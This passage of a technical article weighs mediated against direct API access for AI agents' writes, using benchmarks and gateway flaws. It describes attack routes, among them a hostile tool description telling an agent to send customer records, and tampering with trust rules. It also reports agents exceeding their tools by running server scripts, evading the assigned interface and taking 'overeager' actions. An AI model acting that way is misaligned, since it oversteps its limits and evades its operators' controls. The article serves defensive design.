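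GitHub has reduced some of these paths. Version 0.82.9 warns developers about code changes that could start far more workflows than intended. It also flags a switch to `pull_request_target`, a trigger that can give a workflow access to secrets while it handles an outsider's proposed code. From 2 December 2026, GitHub blocks that trigger in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it.

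### The mediation layer as a target

An attacker who controls the mediation layer doesn't need to persuade an agent of anything. GitHub's gateway receives the tokens for the tool servers behind it, as GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* sets out, and GitHub runs it in a container apart from the agent for that reason. Isolation doesn't remove flaws in the gateway's own code, and GitHub fixed several in 2026:

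| Flaw | Possible result | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Logs contained complete session keys | Someone who could read the logs might use a key | The gateway shortens keys in its logs |
| The gateway didn't treat one operation that edits issues as a write | The operation could bypass the integrity rules | GitHub reclassified it in April |
| One sign-in method exempted public repositories from the integrity filter | Untrusted text could reach the agent | GitHub removed the exemption in March |
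| Attackers had compromised an outside security scanner that the project used | The scanner could run hostile code during builds | GitHub replaced the scanner in March |

The second flaw comes from GitHub's *Releases* for the gateway, and the last two from GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March. GitHub published these as fixes, and they are evidence of weaknesses in one product, not of successful attacks on gateways. The misclassified operation is the most instructive, because a gateway that keeps a list of writes will miss any operation nobody added to it. It is safer to treat every unknown operation as a write until someone has checked it.

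An attacker may also change the rules instead of the code. GitHub lets an organisation keep shared lists of trusted users and approval labels in central variables, and adds them to each workflow's own lists when the workflow runs. A security team can use these variables to block a hostile account everywhere at once, but anyone who can edit them can also make a stranger's text trusted in every workflow that uses the filter. A reviewer who reads only the workflow files won't see the change. The shop should require a second person's approval for changes to its rules, keep them where no agent can edit them, and log which version of the rules applied to each write.

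Tool descriptions give attackers a third way to influence an agent. A model chooses tools and fills in their arguments partly from descriptions written by the tool server's developer, so a hostile or compromised server can mislead it with a false description. For example, the description of a tool that looks up delivery times might include an instruction to send the customer's full record "to improve accuracy". The agent would then send private data in a call that appears to be a read. GitHub's *Security Architecture* includes untrusted tool servers in its threat model and assumes that a compromised component may do anything its privileges permit.

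Companies can restrict which servers their agents use. GitHub, for example, lets enterprise owners allow or deny particular MCP servers for its Copilot products. But an approved server can later change its tool descriptions. A gateway could store a hash of each tool's description and schema when a person approves them, and hide the tool if either changes. It should also limit the arguments, so that a delivery tool, for example, accepts only an order number.

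## What does mediation cost, and when is direct API access better?

Somebody has to write a mediation layer, run it and repair it when the API behind it changes. The layer also delays writes and blocks some legitimate ones. An agent with direct access can use every operation the API offers and gets the API's own response immediately, and its owner has less code to maintain. Models have also learned many public APIs and command-line tools in training. An agent behind a well-built proxy can still have most of these advantages.

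### What an agent loses with a fixed list of tools

The strongest evidence for direct access comes from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026), a paper by ServiceNow researchers. They gave agents 729 tasks on ServiceNow, GitLab (a code host) and ERPNext (an open-source system for running a business). Some agents used off-the-shelf MCP servers, while others called the APIs themselves from a terminal.

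| Model | Success with MCP tools | Cost per task | Success with direct API calls | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | $0.51 | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | $0.58 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | $0.23 | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | $0.11 | 77.5% | $0.09 |

Much of the gap came from missing operations. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools, but none for ordering from the service catalogue, reading a dashboard chart or working on problem records. These and a few other omissions ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. On the 444 tasks that the tools covered, the MCP agents succeeded 52% to 60% of the time, and the agents with direct API access 73% to 79%. Some of the remaining gap came from missing fields. A tool for creating incidents may accept only a handful of fields, while the API accepts dozens.

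The researchers then replaced the whole catalogue with one general tool:

```text
api_call(method, path, body, query)
```

The tool adds the credential to each request, and the agent has no terminal. With this setup, Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each, and Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% at $0.25. Both did slightly better than with a terminal, at a much lower cost. An agent can therefore use nearly the whole API without holding the credential, and a proxy behind the tool could check every request. The study is strong evidence against narrow catalogues but weak evidence against mediation. Rules for the general tool are harder to write, because the proxy has to work out the operation from a path and a body, whereas a tool name like `create_ticket` identifies it.

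A terminal still has uses that these tasks barely tested. A script can upload files, or update dozens of records in a loop with a single tool call. The loop is convenient for a cleanup job, but it also lets one mistake spread to many records.

Access to the official documentation made little difference overall. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 71.8% of tasks with it and 72.7% without. Documentation did raise that model's success rate by 4.7 points on ERPNext, the least common of the three systems, which fits the idea that models already know the popular APIs. Models aren't trained on a company's private API, so a wrapper with clear descriptions should help more there.

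Smaller models may also struggle with raw APIs. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) found that only the expensive models could use them, while cheap ones succeeded with a command-line tool. Bechard and colleagues' results weaken this concern slightly, because Qwen-3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one workstation, completed 54.5% of the tasks with direct calls and 31.9% with the MCP tools.

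None of this establishes that direct access is safe. The tasks included no attacks, and the scoring checked that the requested change existed but not whether anything else had changed, though a separate audit of the agents' requests found few unintended writes. The test harness also put the credentials in settings that the agent could read. Bechard and colleagues recommend keeping them in a local proxy instead.

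### The same operations through different interfaces

When the available operations are identical, the advantage of the command line mostly disappears. Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs. CLI*, built 50 long office tasks and generated a command for every MCP tool, so that both interfaces could do exactly the same things. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did better with commands on tasks that involved searching through a lot of data (17.7% against 8.5%) and worse on lighter ones (7.3% against 11.8%). Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded about equally often with either, but time and cost still differed:

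| Model | Interface | Median time | Tokens per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | MCP | 423 s | 2.2 million | $18.90 |
| Opus 4.8 | Command line | 597 s | 3.9 million | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | MCP | 223 s | 3.5 million | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Command line | 267 s | 2.4 million | $12.80 |

The command line was slower for both models, partly because the agents spent extra steps finding out which commands existed. It was cheaper for only one of them. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to the harness, the software that runs the model. Claude Code saved large tool results to files, while the OpenAI harness that ran GPT-5.5 sent them to the model again with each call.

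Other comparisons vary just as much. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find an issue on GitHub, patch a file and open a pull request. Across 13 matched pairs, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Both interfaces failed in 3 of 19 runs. The choice of harness made a difference of up to 20 times. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) found that one model, Qwen3-14B, scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP on simulated household tasks, but 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP on shopping tasks. Nordic APIs' *MCP vs. CLI* reports a benchmark by Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, in which MCP won on GitHub's API by 91.7% to 83.3% and used about a third of the tokens.

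A company therefore shouldn't give up its checks in the hope of saving tokens. It can often save more by changing how the harness delivers tool descriptions. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) puts the descriptions loaded upfront at 2,000 to 55,000 tokens, or about 170 if the agent gets two general tools, one to look up operations and one to run them. With general tools, a gateway has to read the arguments to identify which operation is running, as with Atlassian's `executeWrite`.

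Alier Forment and colleagues also noticed that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use. For the MCP runs, the researchers gave the MCP server its own credential and emptied the shell's settings so GitHub's command-line tool could not sign in. A company that wants its agents to stay behind a gateway needs to do the same.

### Milliseconds for machines, minutes for people

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes a mediation layer that intercepts tool calls in the agent's client library and sends them to a gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from each call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and applies the company's policies. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The gateway ran locally, so one in a distant data centre would add network time.

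Other measurements suggest that fixed rules are cheap and that model judgements are not:

| Layer | How it decides | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentWall* (2026) | Local rules | 0.2 ms per decision |
| Conditional database writes | A version, a condition or a transaction | 0.10 to 0.68 ms per write |
| AEGIS | Patterns and policies in a gateway | 8.3 ms per call |
| ActPlane | Rules in the operating system | 1.9% to 8.4% more running time |
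| *AgentBouncer* (2026) | A model judges critical system calls | 79% more time per task |

The database figures come from Zheng, Long and colleagues. A single model turn takes 2 to 10 seconds, according to Zheng, Wu and colleagues, so nobody would notice the first three delays, or the few microseconds Atomix adds to a step. AgentBouncer noticeably lengthened an average coding task, from 60 to 108 seconds, though its extra model calls cost only $0.0036 per task. An older system, AgentSentinel, called a model about 64 times per task and added 356% to the running time.

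When AEGIS holds a call for human review, the agent stops completely. Its software checks every two seconds for a decision and stops waiting after five minutes, so a reviewer who is away for that time misses the request. Even a reviewer who answers in three minutes delays the write more than 20,000 times as long as the median automatic check. Staging the write lets the agent keep working, but without the immediate feedback that direct access provides.

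Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a rough idea of how much waiting for approval slows work. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. In auto mode, a model reviews commands instead of the user. At business customers that adopted it, people who used the mode completed about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive to begin with, so fewer interruptions may not explain the whole difference.

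### Good writes that the layer blocks

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test suite and 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries containing the word `OR`, which also appears in a common attack. With a sample of 500, the true rate of wrongly blocked calls for similar work could plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.6%. The attacks all used known techniques, so the result is weak evidence that AEGIS would block new ones. AEGIS also cannot check calls the agent makes outside the client library.

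How often a gate blocks harmless writes depends heavily on how closely its rule matches the danger. Zhang, Kweon and Han replayed the 49 correct writes in the airline benchmark through their gate, and it blocked none of them, whereas Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate was nearly always wrong. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested a guard that refuses a write if anything in the system has changed, and it blocked every write that followed a harmless change. They also cite a study in which generic monitoring rules fired on 29.3% of harmless agent runs. A run contains many calls, so that figure isn't directly comparable with AEGIS's 1.2%, but that many false alarms would still make an agent tiresome to use.

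A false block does less harm if the agent can find another permitted way to finish. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which usually stops only the offending process or connection and lets the agent continue. Across four models, task success fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. One of the models, GLM-5.2, triggered comparatively many false alarms, but its task success still fell only slightly because the agent saw the failure and made a new plan.

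### When the wrapper lacks an operation

A missing operation can cause a bad write as well as a failed task. In one of Bechard and colleagues' examples, a user wants an iPad Pro. The MCP agent finds it in the catalogue but has no tool for ordering it, so it instead files a support ticket that someone then has to read and close. On the same task, the terminal agent gets two kinds of error from the API, corrects its request and places the order.

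Agents also worked around missing tools in a riskier way. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent created and ran scripts on the ServiceNow server to get data that no tool offered. Those calls are harder to interpret in a log than plain API requests would have been. If a wrapper offers an operation that can run code, keeping the list of tools short does little to restrict the agent.

Some operations are left out deliberately. The ERPNext server had no delete operation, which made ten benchmark tasks impossible. The benchmark counts those tasks as failures, but a company might not want agents to delete records.

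An agent therefore needs a legitimate way to report that it is stuck. GitHub's specification requires every implementation to offer `missing_tool` and `report_incomplete`, which record the problem without changing anything else. The shop could read these reports weekly and add the operations most often reported missing. In the meantime, a general `api_call` that always requires approval can cover rare requests.

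A wrapper can also fall behind the API. If the ticketing vendor makes a new field required, `file_payments_incident` fails until a developer adds it. A nightly test that files and closes a ticket in a practice project would reveal this before the next incident. Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness when agents hold no secrets, since coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools from the machine that runs them.

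### When the layer itself fails

A gate can crash, or fail to reach the system that holds the facts it needs, so its developer has to decide beforehand what happens to the write. When one of Reddy and colleagues' gates raises an error, the harness records the error and lets the call through, so that a bug in a gate can't stop legitimate work. GitHub's specification instead requires the write to be rejected if the input is invalid, a limit is exceeded or an execution error occurs.

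Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 writes a month, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the gate crashes on 50 writes at random. Refusing a write when the gate crashes would block about 50 good writes a month, while permitting it unchecked would let through about one harmful write every 20 months. If crashes are random, permitting looks reasonable for comments on internal tickets. But an attacker who discovers that a very long ticket description crashes the gate can include one in every harmful write. AEGIS guards against a version of this attack by treating a call as suspicious when its arguments contain more text than the extractor can process.

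The developer has this choice only while the rest of the layer is running. If the gateway holds the only credential and goes down completely, the agent can't write anything. That is safe, but it may happen during an outage, when the shop most needs to deploy a fix. The on-call engineer should have a separate way to deploy that the agent can't use.

A mediation layer can also hold a write until the gate recovers, which works better for a ticket than for an urgent rollback. When writes are related, GitHub's software refuses any write whose dependency on another is missing, ambiguous or circular. If a code push fails, the software cancels the remaining writes, except other code pushes, and records the reason. This prevents it from posting a comment about a fix that was never pushed.

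### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a shop's agents make 10,000 writes a month, of which 0.1% are harmful. The mediation layer catches 90% of the harmful writes and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones.

```text
harmful writes          10,000 × 0.1%  =    10
harms prevented             10 × 90%   =     9
good writes             10,000 − 10    = 9,990
good writes blocked      9,990 × 1%    ≈   100
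break-even                 100 ÷ 9     ≈    11
```

Ignoring upkeep, the mediation layer is worthwhile if an average harm is worse than about 11 false blocks. If each false block wastes ten minutes of an engineer's time, that threshold is a little under two hours. Upkeep of 20 hours a month takes as much time as another 120 false blocks, which raises the threshold to about 24 false blocks, or four hours.

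The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Harms prevented | Good writes blocked | Break-even, in false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 100 | 11 |
| Only 0.01% of writes are harmful | 0.9 | 100 | 111 |
| The layer blocks only 0.1% of good writes | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| The error rates of Claude Code's auto mode | 8.3 | 40 | 4.8 |

The last row uses rates that Anthropic published and Backslash Security reports. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, which went beyond what the user wanted. These rates are for coding agents, so they would not transfer exactly to tickets and deployments.

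When a kind of mistake is rare, reducing false blocks from 1% to 0.1% lowers the threshold far more than raising the catch rate from 90% to 99%, which lowers it only from 11 to 10. The average also hides differences in severity. A hundred misfiled tickets may do less harm than one deleted database, and a layer that catches 90% of harms can still miss the deletion. An attacker can also raise the share of harmful writes overnight. The shop should therefore do this calculation separately for each kind of write.

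### Narrow tokens and protections in the API

A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by relying on the external system for protection. The agent gets direct access with a token that covers only its job, and the API enforces the same rules for everyone. For example, Railway's API now delays deletions by 48 hours. These rules cover every API call, even one made with a stray token the agent found, and the company has no extra software to maintain.

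For tools that already enforce their own rules, as most of the benchmark's shop tools do, Reddy and colleagues advise skipping the redundant gate or putting the policy inside the tool. Bechard and colleagues treat the credential as the main point of control and suggest service accounts limited to a role, read-only credentials for agents that only look things up, and audit logs on the platform. They think a list of permitted shell commands is a poor substitute, since one permitted `curl` command reaches the entire API.

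Abdelwahab describes two more protections at Railway. The platform can collect changes to a project and show the differences before they take effect, and an administrator can restrict an environment so that other members can deploy to it through git but can't see its settings. A customer should test whether these protections apply to API calls as well as to the dashboard, because in the PocketOS case the dashboard had a protection that the API lacked.

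With this option, the vendor decides how narrow a token can be, and its API can't check facts that the company keeps elsewhere, such as a release freeze in a calendar. A delay on deletions also doesn't prevent leaks. Mediation is worth adding for the rules that the API can't enforce.

### Choosing for each kind of write

Direct access applies to everything a token permits. If the ticketing system has no token that allows comments alone, giving an agent direct access for comments also lets it edit and close tickets, and the shop has to judge the token by the worst of those writes. With that condition, a reasonable starting point for the shop is:

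| Kind of write | Access | Reason | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on an internal ticket | Direct, with a token for comments only | A colleague can correct it, and a false block may cost more than a typical mistake | Check it if the ticket is public or the token allows more |
| Ticket change | Checked | One mistake is cheap, but the same permission could close thousands of tickets | Allow direct access if the ticketing system enforces the projects, fields and limits itself |
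| Staging deployment | Direct, with a token for staging only | The agent needs to see the result and try again, and the deployment system can require passing tests | Check it if staging shares data or credentials with production |
| Production deployment | Held for approval, after automatic checks | It reaches customers, and a few minutes' wait usually costs less than a bad release | Check it without a hold if the old version can return automatically and the release changes no data |
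| Deletion | Held for approval, with a delay in the API | It may destroy the only copy | Allow direct access for temporary resources in an isolated test account |
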